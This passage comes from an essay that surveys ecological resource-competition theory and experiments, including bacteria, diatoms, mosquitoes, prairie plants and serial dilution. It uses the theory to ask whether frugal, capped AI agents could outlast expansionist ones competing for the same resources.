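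The rival can change too, and it could end up with the lower R* by copying how the frugal agent copes with scarcity. An unbounded frugal agent faces that danger only until its rival dies out, but a capped one faces it indefinitely because its restraint leaves the expansionist with 48.9 units. To last, a capped agent must therefore keep lowering its R* even though it doesn't want to grow.

A growing economy shifts the balance further toward the expansionist. If the supply level rises from 100 to 1,000, the frugal agent still holds 50 units, while the expansionist's holdings rise from 48.9 to 948.9. The frugal agent's share of all stock therefore falls from about half to 5 per cent. This does it no harm in these equations, because the agents affect each other only by using the resource. If size gave an agent the power to take a rival's stock or block its access, the frugal agent's low requirement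 would no longer ensure its safety.

Lobry and Harmand tested a mild form of such interference by letting each species' growth fall with its rivals' numbers as well as its own. All four species still coexisted when the rivals' numbers counted for a tenth as much as the species' own, but at least one died out when they counted for 55 per cent as much. They conclude that, in general, coexistence requires competition to be stronger within each species than between species. A low requirement also no longer protects the capped agent if its rival's risk of removal falls as the rival grows, as in the model by Griffin and colleagues.

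The limit can also come from outside the agents. Griffin and colleagues describe work in control theory in which the operator of a chemostat adjusts the outflow according to the densities of two competing organisms. If the outflow is a suitable linear function of those densities, the two organisms coexist at a steady state, which the system reaches from any starting point where both are present. The competitors do not need to restrain themselves, but the operator must be able to measure both populations and control the outflow in a way that neither can disrupt.

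## Laboratory and field experiments on the lowest-requirement rule

Ecologists can test the rule strictly in a chemostat, because the pump that feeds and drains the vessel sets the loss rate. The experimenter grows each competitor alone, measures its growth at different nutrient levels, and calculates its break-even level at the planned flow. The experimenter then predicts that the competitor with the lowest break-even level will win, and grows them together to check. Because the prediction relies only on measurements of competitors grown alone, it can fail if they affect one another in any way other than by using up the same nutrient.

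### Bacteria competing for tryptophan

Hsu's mathematical proof came first, and *Sensitivity and Bifurcation Analysis of a DAE Model* (2018) credits Hansen and Hubbell with the later experimental test. Their 1980 paper, *Single-Nutrient Microbial Competition*, reports three contests between bacteria that cannot make the amino acid tryptophan and must get it from the feed. Hansen and Hubbell grew each strain alone to measure its maximum growth rate and its half-saturation constant, the K of the Monod curve. They combined these with the loss rate to calculate J, another name for the break-even level. The strain with the smallest J should win, as Winkler, Boets and colleagues (2017) explain in *Effect of the dilution rate on microbial competition*.

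The table gives K and the break-even levels in micrograms of tryptophan per litre, and the rates per hour. The drug is the antibiotic nalidixic acid.

| Contest | Loss rate | Strain | K | Maximum growth rate | Break-even level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | *Escherichia coli* | 3.0 | 0.81 | 0.24 | won |
| 1 | 0.060 | *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 310 | 0.91 | 21.9 | lost |
| 2 | 0.075 | *E. coli*, drug-sensitive | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.14 | won |
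| 2 | 0.075 | *E. coli*, drug-resistant | 1.6 | 0.68 | 0.20 | lost |
| 3, drug added | 0.075 | *E. coli*, drug-sensitive | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.20 | persisted |
| 3, drug added | 0.075 | *E. coli*, drug-resistant | 1.6 | 0.68 | 0.20 | persisted |

The break-even level correctly predicted the outcome of all three contests. Maximum growth rate alone would have been a poor predictor, because the strain with the higher rate lost the first contest, won the second and tied the third.

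In the third contest, Hansen and Hubbell used the same two strains as in the second but added a low dose of the drug. This slowed the sensitive strain and brought the two break-even levels almost together, and both strains then persisted. Because they changed the sensitive strain's break-even level while keeping the same strains and feed, this was an unusually direct test of whether that level causes the outcome.

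*Pseudomonas* lost the first contest despite its higher maximum growth rate, which confirms that a high maximum growth rate helps little under scarcity. By these constants, it outgrows *E. coli* only when tryptophan exceeds roughly 2,500 micrograms per litre, about ten thousand times *E. coli*'s break-even level, so in a vessel short of tryptophan it was never the faster of the two. The contest therefore does not show a competitor taking an early lead and then losing it, as the expansionist does in the worked example, though someone defending the hopeful lesson would probably cite it.

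The same constants imply that, once the winner has drawn the tryptophan down, the *Pseudomonas* population would halve about every 12 hours, and that of the resistant *E. coli* in the second contest about every 32 hours. In the third contest, the break-even levels differ by little more than one per cent, and the population of the strain with the higher level would halve only about once a month. The apparent coexistence of those two strains could therefore be exclusion that is too slow to notice.

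### Changing the conditions to change the winner

When the theory correctly predicts which of two species will win under one set of conditions, the winner may simply be the hardier organism. Experimenters can rule this out by changing the conditions so that the theory predicts the opposite result, and showing that the other species then wins.

Tilman tested the rule in 1976 and 1977 with *Asterionella* and *Cyclotella*, the two diatoms whose zero-growth lines cross. He measured how each grew alone at different concentrations of phosphate and silicate, then grew them together at different ratios of the two nutrients to see whether the outcome switched where the theory predicted. In *Resource Competition Between Plankton Algae* (1977), he reported that these responses explained the outcomes of 76 long-term competition experiments and most of the variation in the two species' relative abundance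 along a natural silicate and phosphate gradient in Lake Michigan.

Algae can store nutrients inside their cells, so their growth depends partly on what they took up earlier. The Monod curve behind the diatom forecasts ignores this. A second model that tracked the stored nutrients gave the same qualitative results as the Monod model, and at steady state each model's parameters can be converted into the other's.

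The rule was harder to test with four diatoms from Lake Michigan, because their phosphate requirements were very similar. *Tabellaria* needed more silicate than *Fragilaria* or *Asterionella* did, and more phosphate than *Synedra*. The other three displaced it at every ratio of silicate to phosphate, as predicted.

Temperature can reverse a ranking too. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* reports experiments in which *Asterionella* competed with another diatom, *Synedra ulna*, at 8 to 24 °C. A model based on how each species grew on silicate, measured after it had acclimated to a given temperature, predicted that *Asterionella* would displace *Synedra* below 20 °C and be displaced by it above 20 °C. Both predictions were correct. The model also approximated how the populations and the nutrient rose and fell during the experiments, which is harder than predicting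 the winner.

The loss rate matters most in a contest between fast and slow growers. Winkler and colleagues studied two bacteria that feed on nitrite in wastewater. *Nitrospira* grows slowly but copes with very little nitrite, while *Nitrobacter* grows faster and needs more. They established *Nitrobacter* in a reactor, set the loss rate at about 0.6 per day, just below *Nitrospira*'s maximum growth rate, and added enough *Nitrospira* to make up a quarter of the cells. The share of *Nitrobacter* then fell, matching their simulation. The established, faster-growing majority therefore lost to a newcomer with a lower nitrite requirement, even though the loss rate left the newcomer little margin.

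The match with the simulation is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the simulated loss rate was 0.58 per day rather than the nominal 0.6. Winkler and colleagues attribute the difference to inaccuracies in the pump, which is plausible, but small differences matter this close to *Nitrospira*'s limit. In their simulations, raising the loss rate from 0.58 to 0.63 increased the time needed to wash out *Nitrobacter* from 100 hours to more than 1,000.

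The break-even formula predicts that *Nitrospira* should leave about 0.8 milligrams of nitrite nitrogen per litre at this loss rate, but the measurements showed none in the outflow. Winkler and colleagues suggest that bacteria growing on the reactor walls may have consumed it. The forecast correctly identified the winner, but the experiment did not confirm the nitrite level that is supposed to decide the competition.

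At a high enough loss rate the ranking should reverse, as it did for the two invented agents in the mathematical section. Winkler and colleagues give *Nitrobacter* a K of 1.5 milligrams per litre and a maximum growth rate of 1.0 per day, and *Nitrospira* a K of 0.12 and a maximum growth rate of 0.67. With these values, the ranking reverses at a loss rate of about 0.64 per day. Between 0.64 and 0.67, *Nitrospira* could live alone but would lose to *Nitrobacter*. Winkler and colleagues found this reversal in calculations and simulations but did not observe it in a reactor.

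How narrow this window is, and so how much reversals matter in practice, depends heavily on one uncertain number, *Nitrobacter*'s K. Published values run from 0.21 to 2.8 milligrams per litre. At the lowest value, the switch would come at about 0.23 per day, and the fast grower would win over about two-thirds of the range in which the slow one can survive. Disagreement of this size is common in microbiology. Published values of K for *E. coli* growing on glucose span more than three orders of magnitude, partly because such low sugar concentrations are hard to measure and partly because the bacteria adapt during the measurement. Anyone who took the constants from the literature instead of measuring them under the conditions of the contest could easily forecast the wrong winner.

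### Mosquitoes and prairie plants

Bacteria multiply quickly enough to approach equilibrium within days or weeks, but most animals and plants don't. In *Competitive Abilities in Experimental Microcosms Are Accurately Predicted by a Demographic Index*, Murrell and Juliano (2012) observe that the lowest-requirement rule had support from experiments on single-celled organisms but had rarely been tested well on animals, probably because it is hard to raise animal populations to equilibrium.

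They got around this by estimating the break-even level from a single generation. They raised three species of mosquito from egg to adult on different amounts of detritus (dead organic matter), calculated how fast a population would grow at each amount, and used the results to estimate how much detritus each species needed for zero growth. These estimates differed clearly among the species and accurately predicted their competitive abilities. The method is useful beyond mosquitoes because a forecaster can sometimes estimate which competitor would win at equilibrium without waiting for one.

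The longest of these was a field experiment by Dybzinski and Tilman (2007), *Resource use patterns predict long-term outcomes of plant competition*, which followed six species of perennial prairie plant for 11 years. They grew each species alone to determine its requirements for soil nitrate and light, and planted eight pairs of species together.

In six of the eight pairs, one species had the lower requirement for both nitrate and light, and it excluded the other. In the remaining two pairs, each species had the lower requirement for one of the resources, and both persisted. All eight results agree with the theory, but Dybzinski and Tilman say it is unclear whether resource competition alone caused the coexistence in those two pairs.

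In the six exclusions, the winner needed less of both nitrate and light, so the result alone can't show which resource decided the outcome. Differences in nitrate requirement affected the speed of exclusion more on nitrogen-poor soils, and differences in light requirement affected it more on nitrogen-rich soils, where less light was available. This is what one would expect if the scarcer resource decided the outcome. Exclusion was also slower when the two species' requirements were closer together, as the tryptophan constants would suggest.

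Dybzinski and Tilman checked two other explanations, and neither accounted for the results. One was that the winners had simply started with more plants. The other was neutrality, the idea that the species are equal competitors whose numbers drift by chance.

The plots in the 11-year field experiment were carefully managed, with uniform, regularly watered soil, densely sown seed, and little disturbance or grazing. Far more species coexist in real prairies than did in these plots. Dybzinski and Tilman take this to suggest that other mechanisms of coexistence help maintain natural diversity, so the rule can correctly predict which species will win in a uniform plot without describing what happens across a whole prairie.

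### The dispute over the published record

Ecologists have disagreed about how well the evidence supports the rule overall, partly because they counted different things. *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis* (Miller, Burns and colleagues, 2007) defends a review that the group published in 2005. The review covered 1,333 papers that cite Tilman's 1980 article or 1982 book. Only 26 of these contained a well-designed test. Those 26 papers yielded 42 tests of separate predictions, and about 75 per cent of the tests supported the theory.

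That percentage covers all of resource-ratio theory, including its prediction about how the dominant species changes with the ratio of available resources, which 13 of 16 tests supported. Miller and colleagues counted eight papers for and five against the narrower claim that the species with the lowest break-even level wins, a weaker record than that of the theory overall.

Wilson, Spijkerman and Huisman (2007), in _Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R* Concept?_, re-examined the same 13 papers and judged that 12 supported the prediction. They argued that the experimental conditions in the other paper did not allow a proper test. They knew some of the disputed studies well, and they added that the review had not counted many other supporting experiments on microbes and aquatic life.

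The counts of eight to five and twelve to nothing differ because of disagreement over how to read about five papers. Miller and colleagues replied that their review had also found that most well-conducted experiments support the theory. They were concerned that there were too few good tests, that most of these used freshwater algae and similar organisms in laboratories or small artificial ecosystems, and that researchers had barely examined the predictions about rates of supply and consumption. Wilson and colleagues claim strong support "at least from studies with bacteria, phytoplankton, and zooplankton". Neither position gives much reason for confidence that the theory holds for other kinds of competitors.

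The theory has held up very well in studies of drifting algae. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a count by Wilson and colleagues of 25 studies, all but two of which strongly supported the theory.

These tallies have two weaknesses that reading the papers more carefully can't fix. They leave out failed experiments that were never published, and they treat the papers as independent, although a small circle produced several of the classic ones. Tilman names Hubbell as one of two people who guided his thesis work, Hubbell later co-authored the tryptophan experiment, and Tilman co-authored the prairie one. These ties are no reason to distrust the results, but they make confirmation from other groups, such as the work on mosquitoes and nitrite bacteria, worth more than just one more paper in the tally.

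Brauer and colleagues describe a continuing debate over how much the outcome of competition depends on the ratio of nutrients and how much on their absolute amounts. In experiments with a phytoplankton community from the North Sea, higher nutrient loads changed which species were common even when the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus stayed the same. When nutrients were plentiful, the algae competed for light instead. A competitor that wins when one resource is scarce may therefore have no advantage when a different resource becomes scarce.

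### Where forecasts from separate growth go wrong

The experiments provide strong causal evidence for the rule under controlled conditions. Changing the nutrient ratio, the temperature or a strain's sensitivity to a drug changed the outcome in the way the measured requirements predicted. Most of the failures involve something that researchers cannot detect by growing each competitor alone.

Felpeto and colleagues (2017) ran long competition experiments in continuous cultures where nitrate was the limiting nutrient. The weaker competitor for nitrate released chemicals that harmed the stronger one, a behaviour called allelopathy. Combining the experiments with a model, they found three possible outcomes, depending on the species' relative abundance at the start: the stronger nitrate competitor could dominate, the weaker one could dominate, or the two could coexist with oscillating numbers.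 With allelopathy, the species with the lower resource requirement can therefore lose if its competitor starts out abundant enough.

A bacterial experiment published in 2024 points to the same conclusion, though it did not measure break-even levels. *Predicting bacterial interaction outcomes from monoculture growth and supernatant assays* ranked four species by how well each grew alone in one medium and compared this with how well each competed in mixed cultures. Three of the species kept their order, but the fourth, which grew only moderately well alone, outcompeted all the others in mixed cultures.

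To find out why, they grew each species in liquid where another species had already lived. The liquid left by the unexpected winner strongly inhibited every other species. Inhibiting a rival did not guarantee a win, however, since the weakest grower also strongly inhibited one of the others and still finished last. The researchers drew forecasting rules from these results but call them tentative. The rules were derived from the same contests they explain, so they still need to be tested on other species.

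Rivals can also help one another. Agawin and colleagues (2007) grew three kinds of microbe at different nitrate levels, after calibrating a model on each species alone. When the nitrate supply was high, *Synechococcus bacillaris*, the species that could persist at the lowest light level, excluded the others, as predicted. When the supply was low, the nitrogen-fixing *Cyanothece* released nitrogen that *Synechococcus* could use, and the two coexisted stably. The model included this release, and its predictions generally matched the results well. The theory can therefore account for such interactions if the modeller knows about them beforehand. The economic equivalent would be trade, where one agent's product is another's scarce input, and ranking agents by their separate requirements would miss it.

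Crowding can change how organisms compete. *A shift from exploitation to interference competition with increasing density* questions treating microbes in chemostats as textbook examples of competition through shared food alone. Conditions as uniform as a chemostat's are rare in nature, so the paper's experiment ran for 72 hours in 50-millilitre tubes where food was unevenly spread. As density rose, the consumers went from competing through food to interfering with one another directly. A forecast based on how competitors behave when sparse could therefore fail once they fill the available space, when a shared resource becomes most limiting.

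In other cases the competitors themselves change during the contest, so the requirement that predicts the winner at the start may be out of date before the end. Researchers moved *E. coli* from a glucose-starved chemostat into a medium with excess glucose. Its maximum growth rate was 0.52 per hour after a delay of a few hours, and rose to 0.80 after 120 generations and several transfers to fresh medium. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* also notes that ecologists can expect the break-even level to evolve when a resource is scarce, because it affects which genotypes survive.

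Much less is known about how well measured requirements predict the outcome in natural communities, which combine all these complications. The North Sea experiments give some indication. Four of the five predictions held, including that different shortages would favour different species, and small species excluded larger ones. But diatoms, cyanobacteria and green algae coexisted in every treatment, so the mixture was more diverse than the theory allowed.

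In a closed vessel, the experimenter also chooses which species compete. In an open system, new species arrive, and any of them may need less of the resource than the current winner. A losing species may also persist indefinitely if immigrants replace its losses. The rule may still predict each contest correctly, but the competitors would keep changing.

Changes of strategy are even further from what these experiments tested. *E. coli* adapted over many generations, without knowledge of its rivals. The algae, bacteria and prairie grasses couldn't deliberately copy a more frugal rival or cut off that rival's supply, so the results can't show whether a low requirement would protect an agent against a rival that can do either.

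## When the faster grower wins or survives: uneven supply and early seizure

The rule that the lowest requirement wins assumes that the supply is steady and that every competitor has equal access to it. If the supply comes in bursts, a fast grower can do most of its growth while the resource is plentiful, and scarcity may not last long enough for it to lose its lead. If one competitor reaches the resource first, its rivals compete only for what it leaves. In either case, the agent with the higher break-even level can survive or win.

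### Gleaners and opportunists

Ecologists use "gleaner" for a competitor that does best when the resource is scarce and "opportunist" for one that does best when it is abundant. Yamamichi and Letten (2022), in *Extending the gleaner–opportunist trade-off*, credit Stewart and Levin (1973) with first showing that a seasonal supply could let the two types coexist. The names apparently come from Grover (1990), whose gleaner has a low R* and a low maximum growth rate, while his opportunist is high on both.

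Their growth curves therefore cross. In the running example, the frugal agent is the gleaner, the expansionist is the opportunist, and the curves cross at a resource level of 8.

Suppose the supply comes as one batch of 100 units instead of a steady inflow. Each agent starts with 0.01 units of stock, and nothing wears out before the batch is gone. After about ten days, the resource has fallen to 8 units and the expansionist holds roughly 98 per cent of all stock. From then on the frugal agent grows faster relative to its size, but it is so small that it gets only about a quarter of a unit from the last 8 and finishes with less than 2 units.

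Microbiologists create these conditions on purpose through serial dilution. They let a culture use up its nutrient, move a small part of it into fresh medium, and repeat. If they carried over one part in 5,000 in this example, the second batch would start with about as much stock as the first, but nearly all of it would belong to the expansionist. By the end of the second batch, the frugal agent's share would be about 0.05 per cent. The frugal agent has the lower R*, but the resource is never scarce for long enough for that advantage to make up for its slow start.

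### Batch size and the early-bird effect

*Nutrient levels and trade-offs control diversity in a serial dilution ecosystem* (Erez, Lopez, Weiner and colleagues, 2020) studies a mathematical model of this procedure with several nutrients. Each species can make only a limited amount of enzyme, which it divides among the nutrients. Species that are good at using whatever is most abundant at the start of a batch multiply first. By the time other species' favoured nutrients matter, these "early birds" are numerous enough to take most of those too. The other species use what remains more efficiently, but they are too few to benefit.

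With small batches, the model behaves much like a chemostat. Larger batches strengthen the early-bird effect, but only up to a point. *Mathematical modeling and intuition in microbiology* (2026) attributes this limit to saturation: growth rates level off when nutrients are abundant, so adding more eventually stops increasing the early birds' advantage. The frugal agent in the running example would still be at a disadvantage under saturation, because its growth levels off at half the expansionist's rate.

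The model is mainly about how many species survive, and its early birds specialise in particular nutrients, so it does not directly test the one-resource rule. Erez and colleagues also observed a "single-nutrient" version of the effect, which is closer to the contest between the two agents.

For those agents, batch size alone can change the winner. Suppose each batch runs until the resource is gone, and the experimenter then moves a hundredth of the stock into the next batch. The same growth curves give three outcomes:

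- with batches of less than about 10.7 units, only the frugal agent survives;
- with batches of about 10.7 to 13 units, both survive;
- with larger batches, only the expansionist survives.

In a batch of 8 units or less, the frugal agent grows faster throughout. In a slightly larger batch, the expansionist leads at first, but the frugal agent can overtake it as the resource runs out. Above 13 units, the frugal agent no longer catches up. The agents are the same in all three cases, so someone who knew only their break-even levels would predict the wrong winner for every batch above 13 units.

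### Regular cycles of plenty and scarcity

Serial dilution resets the competition abruptly. In *Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models*, Burkart, Willeke and Frey (2023) studied a resource supply that switches between abundance and scarcity at regular intervals. In their basic model, no resource is available during the scarce phase, and both competitors' populations shrink at the same rate until it returns.

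They ran one gleaner and one opportunist through cycles of equal length, changing only the share of each cycle in which the resource was present. When the resource was always present, the opportunist led early but the gleaner overtook it, as the standard theory predicts. The gleaner also won when the resource was present 75 per cent of the time. At about 64 per cent the two coexisted, and at 61 per cent the opportunist won.

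When the cycles are short, a competitor must grow enough while the resource is present to cover its losses over the whole cycle. If both agents in the running example lose a tenth of their stock a day and the resource is present for a quarter of the time, they must grow at 0.4 a day during that time to replace their losses. This has the same effect as quadrupling the loss rate under a steady supply, and high loss rates favour the faster grower.

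If we apply Burkart and colleagues' formulas to the two agents, with 100 units of the resource present in the good phase, the frugal agent wins when the resource is present more than 22.5 per cent of the time. The expansionist wins between 11 and 22.5 per cent, and neither survives below 11 per cent. At 22.5 per cent, the required growth rate is 0.1 / 0.225, or about 0.44 a day, which is the rate at which the two growth curves cross.

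Uneven supply therefore favours the faster grower only sometimes. It does so when good times are too short for the gleaner's advantage to build up but still let the faster grower recover, and bad times are long enough to shrink both populations.

The result also changes if a little of the resource remains in bad times, because the gleaner can use it and the opportunist mostly cannot. Burkart and colleagues found that the opportunist can still win when cycles are short, but that the gleaner wins when they are very long, however much of each cycle is good. At intermediate lengths, both persist under some conditions. A long recession with some work remaining would thus favour frugal agents, while repeated complete interruptions could favour expansionist ones.

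This assumes that famine harms both competitors equally. *Population dynamics of generalist and specialist strategies under feast-famine cycles* instead models microbes that die faster during a famine if they grow faster during the feast before it. The strength of this trade-off helped determine which way of using nutrients became dominant. An expansionist agent would face a similar disadvantage if its equipment were expensive to keep idle, but not if it could shut down cheaply.

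### Why both can persist, and for how long

When supply fluctuates, a gleaner and an opportunist coexist only if each can grow when it is rare and the other is common. This requires each to create conditions that help its rival. An opportunist uses up a fresh supply quickly, leaving a long period of scarcity in which a rare gleaner does relatively well. A gleaner uses up the supply slowly, so it stays abundant for longer, which helps a rare opportunist. This happens in the running example with batches of about 12 units.

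The competitors can also cause the fluctuations. If the resource is a living prey, a consumer whose feeding levels off when prey is abundant can make both populations rise and fall in cycles. An opportunist whose growth doesn't level off in the same way may then enter when prey is plentiful. Armstrong and McGehee's work on exclusion made this mechanism well known, and ecologists sometimes name it after them.

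If the effects run the other way, with the gleaner steadying the supply and the opportunist making it fluctuate, each creates the conditions that favor it. According to Yamamichi and Letten, whichever arrives first can then keep the other out. An early lead would become permanent without anyone seizing anything.

Coexistence may also end when competitors can change their traits. *On the sympatric evolution and evolutionary stability of coexistence by relative nonlinearity* (Hartig, Münkemüller and colleagues, 2013) models species that can grow faster when resources are plentiful only by growing more slowly when they are scarce. Many pairs of strategies coexisted, but an intermediate strategy would outcompete most of those pairs. Hartig and colleagues limit this result to species whose generations do not overlap and whose resource supply is constant, so the populations themselves cause the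 fluctuations. The result still gives some reason to doubt that fast and thrifty agents would coexist if designers could produce a compromise between them.

It is unclear how often any of this happens in nature. Testing for it requires measuring each species' growth at many resource levels, which is slow, especially with long-lived plants and animals. Yamamichi and Letten defend the importance of the mechanism but acknowledge that there is little evidence either way.

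### Does speed really trade off against thrift?

The hope that modest AI agents will outcompete expansionist ones usually depends on fast growers coping badly with scarcity. Without that trade-off, one competitor could be both the fastest and the most frugal. Under a steady supply, it would lead early and also win at equilibrium, so the modest agent would never catch up.

Kiørboe and Thomas (2020), in *Heterotrophic eukaryotes show a slow-fast continuum, not a gleaner–exploiter trade-off*, looked for the trade-off in data on more than 500 species, from single-celled flagellates to large mammals. They compared maximum clearance rate with maximum ingestion rate. The first measures how quickly an organism can collect food from its surroundings, which matters most when food is scarce. The second is the most it can eat when food is abundant. If the trade-off existed, species with a high clearance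 rate should have a low ingestion rate.

Kiørboe and Thomas instead found that species that were good at collecting scarce food also tended to eat faster when food was abundant. The relationship was positive within every subgroup they examined, and correcting for body mass weakened it but did not reverse it. They concluded that species differ mainly in their overall pace of life, and suggested that the drawback of a faster pace might be greater exposure to predators.

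There is some direct evidence for that trade-off. Nielsen and Kiørboe (2021), in *Foraging trade-offs, flagellar arrangements, and flow architecture of planktonic protists*, visualized the water currents that single-celled flagellates produce to gather food. These currents also attract predators that can sense the flow.

Yamamichi and Letten defended the trade-off in a 2021 reply to Kiørboe and Thomas. The central difficulty is that feeding rates are not population growth rates. A species' break-even level depends on its losses as well as on how well it feeds. If doubling the clearance rate also triples the death rate, the simple formula R* = d / (e × a) raises the break-even level by half. The fast feeder would then be an opportunist, even though it is better at collecting scarce food.

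So the two sides may disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. A trade-off between feeding and safety can produce the same crossing growth curves and the same kind of coexistence. Deaths from causes other than predation could also rise with feeding speed and hide a trade-off in the data. Such a link may be unlikely, but there are too few measurements to rule it out. Kiørboe and Thomas's data do show that slow feeding doesn't imply a low requirement.

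Evidence from microbes is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things. Zhu and Dai (2024), in *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs*, review many cases in which bacteria give up some growth for better survival or adaptability. A cell has a limited capacity to make proteins, so what it uses for one function is unavailable for another. *Mechanisms Generating Dichotomies in the Life Strategies of Heterotrophic Marine Prokaryotes* finds two main life strategies among marine bacteria that live on organic matter, with SAR11 and *Vibrio* as typical examples.

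By contrast, *Trait trade-offs in phagotrophic microalgae* looked for trade-offs among plankton that can both photosynthesise and eat prey. These plankton don't dominate despite their versatility, which suggests a hidden disadvantage. The analysis found no clear evidence of one, except perhaps in a group of ciliates.

A trade-off can also appear in one environment and not in another. In *"Ant" and "Grasshopper" Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, yeast that consumed glucose faster produced less biomass from it when glucose was limited, with a correlation of −0.74. When the researchers included a glucose-rich medium, the relationship was no longer detectable. Biomass per unit of glucose measures conversion efficiency, not R*.

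Even a competitor that is both fastest and most frugal does not always exclude the rest. Yamamichi and Letten give a theoretical example in which such a species coexists with an inferior one. The inferior species' population shrinks less when the resource is nearly gone, and the superior species' growth keeps causing those shortages. The example depends on fluctuations in the resource, because the superior species would exclude the inferior one under a steady supply with equal access.

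### Taking the resource first

In the chemostat, a newcomer with one cell draws on the same mixed solution as an established rival with billions. But light in a forest arrives from above, so a tall tree intercepts it before the plants underneath can use it. Ecologists call this pre-emption.

Competition is size-asymmetric when a larger competitor takes more than its proportional share. A simple formula expresses the degree of asymmetry:

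share of competitor i = Bᵢ^θ / (sum of B^θ over all competitors)

Here B is a competitor's size and θ sets the advantage of being large. With θ = 1, shares are proportional to size, so competitors of 90 and 10 units take 90 and 10 per cent of the resource. With θ = 2, the smaller one's share falls to 1.2 per cent, and it gets a ninth as much per unit of size as the larger one. If the larger competitor is just covering its losses, the smaller one can survive only if it is frugal enough to need less than a ninth as much per unit.

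This difference in access underlies a long disagreement between Tilman and the plant ecologist J. Philip Grime. Grime argued in the 1970s that fast growth and large size make plants strong competitors. He grouped plants by three strategies: competitors, which do best in productive, undisturbed places; stress tolerators, which grow slowly and hold on to their nutrients in poor conditions; and ruderals, which complete their life cycles quickly where disturbance is frequent.

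Grime and Tilman would both expect slow, thrifty plants on poor soil. Tilman argues that these plants compete better for scarce nutrients, while Grime argues that they tolerate conditions in which strong competitors cannot thrive. Some experiments support each view, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about access to resources. Tilman's rule assumes that all competitors face the same resource level, which is roughly true of nutrients in soil. Grime's account fits competition for light better, although in the prairie experiment the species with lower light requirements won.

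Field surveys cannot easily separate the two explanations. In *A slow-fast trait continuum at the whole community level*, the main shared axis of variation from slow to fast traits correlated strongly with land-use intensity (0.74), though birds tended to show the opposite pattern. But intensive use can both enrich supplies and make losses more frequent, and Tilman's own formula favours fast growers when losses are high. Finding fast species on such land therefore does not show that they won by getting to the resource first.

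### A model of leftovers

Qi, DeMalach and colleagues (2019), in *Coexistence under hierarchical resource exploitation*, extended Tilman's theory to the extreme case in which one species has complete priority. The pre-emptor receives the whole inflow, and the other species receives only what passes it unused:

dR₁/dt = g − uptake by the pre-emptor − qR₁

dR₂/dt = qR₁ − uptake by the second species − qR₂

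Here g is the inflow and q is the rate at which unused resource moves on. R₁ and R₂ are the resource levels that the pre-emptor and the second species experience, respectively. The second species does not affect the pre-emptor because it never reduces R₁.

The pre-emptor grows until R₁ falls to R*₁, the pre-emptor's break-even level. If the second species is absent or very rare, R₂ also settles at R*₁, so the second species can grow only if its break-even level is lower. In this model, a trade-off between pre-emption and R* is necessary and sufficient for two viable species to coexist on one resource. If the pre-emptor also has the lower R*, it excludes its rival.

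The more frugal competitor, which has the lower R*, takes everything under equal access but only survives on leftovers under pre-emption. The table below applies the model to the two invented agents, with an inflow of 10 units a day and both q and the loss rate set to 0.1. In two rows, the agent with first access has a ceiling of 50 units.

| First access | Second access | First agent holds | Second agent holds |
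|---|---|---|---|
| expansionist (R* = 1.11) | frugal (R* = 0.25) | 98.9 | 0.86 |
| frugal | expansionist | 99.75 | 0 |
| R* = 1.11, ceiling of 50 | frugal, no ceiling | 50 | 49.75 |
| frugal, ceiling of 50 | expansionist | 50 | 48.9 |

In the first row, the frugal agent survives with less than 1 per cent of all stock. Raising the inflow tenfold would increase the expansionist's stock to about 999 units but leave the frugal agent's at 0.86. Qi and colleagues point out that when two break-even levels are close, the second species' population can be so small that chance alone wipes it out.

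The third row is more favorable to bounded agents, because first access protects one that is too wasteful to survive under equal access. With equal access, an agent with an R* of 1.11 and a ceiling of 50 disappears when it meets an unbounded agent with an R* of 0.25. With first access, it keeps its 50 units because its rival can't reduce the supply it receives. First access protects an expansionist agent just as well.

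Qi and colleagues connect the model to several known patterns. Understory herbs use light that trees leave, and some animals live on food that faster or more aggressive species miss. They also treat the trade-off between competing well and colonising empty sites as a case of the same principle, although the equations differ because organisms occupy space instead of using it up. Their evidence is partly indirect. Among annual plants in southern California, for example, early growers use water before late ones can, but timing affects so many other processes that the model's parameters cannot easily explain which species coexist.

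Pre-emption also doesn't guarantee that the second species will have the lower requirement. In many grasslands, species have disappeared because competition shifted from soil resources to light, and short plants often can't survive on the light that remains. Most real systems lie between complete priority and equal access, so frugality will usually help more than in the first row of the table and less than in a chemostat.

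### Telling which conditions apply

Which agent wins depends on how often the resource is abundant, so the average supply is a poor guide. Suppose the supply level, the amount that would be present if nobody consumed it, is always 20 units. The two agents draw the resource down until it is scarce, and the frugal agent wins. If the supply level is instead 100 for a fifth of the time and zero otherwise, in short cycles, the average is still 20, but the expansionist wins and the frugal agent cannot cover its losses even without a competitor.

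The observer therefore needs to measure how much of the resource is unused over at least one full cycle, and each competitor's growth and losses at the levels that occur. The observer can then calculate how fast each competitor would grow on average when it is rare and its rival is established. If only one can increase when rare, it should win. If both can, they should coexist, and if neither can, the outcome depends on which was there first.

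The other thing to measure is whether holdings can be taken back. Suppose the single batch of 100 units has left the expansionist with 98 per cent of all stock. If the holdings are permanent and no new supply arrives, that division is final. If a steady supply resumes, both agents lose 10 per cent of their stock a day, and the resource is renewed at the same rate, the frugal agent catches up in about four weeks. If both rates are 1 per cent a day, it takes more than five months. Slow turnover therefore makes an early lead last longer, even when the frugal agent would eventually win.

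Turnover alone is not enough for the frugal agent to catch up, however. In the model of leftovers, the pre-emptor also loses a tenth of its stock every day, but the frugal agent never gains on it because the pre-emptor has first access to each new unit of supply. Access to land, electricity or computing power depends largely on property rights, so the observer would have to record both how quickly holders give them up and whether newcomers can obtain them on the same terms as the previous holder.

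## Economic theory: which owners of capital last

If anyone can buy the same assets at the same price, owners of capital compete on equal terms, much like algae in a well-mixed vessel. They affect one another only through the return on capital. The main economic result about which owners still hold anything in the very long run has the same form as the rule that the species with the lowest R* wins.

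### Ramsey's conjecture and its proofs

Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) asked how much a nation should save. It also considered families that own capital, live forever and differ in their rate of time preference, which is how strongly they prefer consumption now to consumption later. A family with a rate of 2 per cent values a pleasure a year away about 2 per cent less than the same pleasure today. Ramsey conjectured that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

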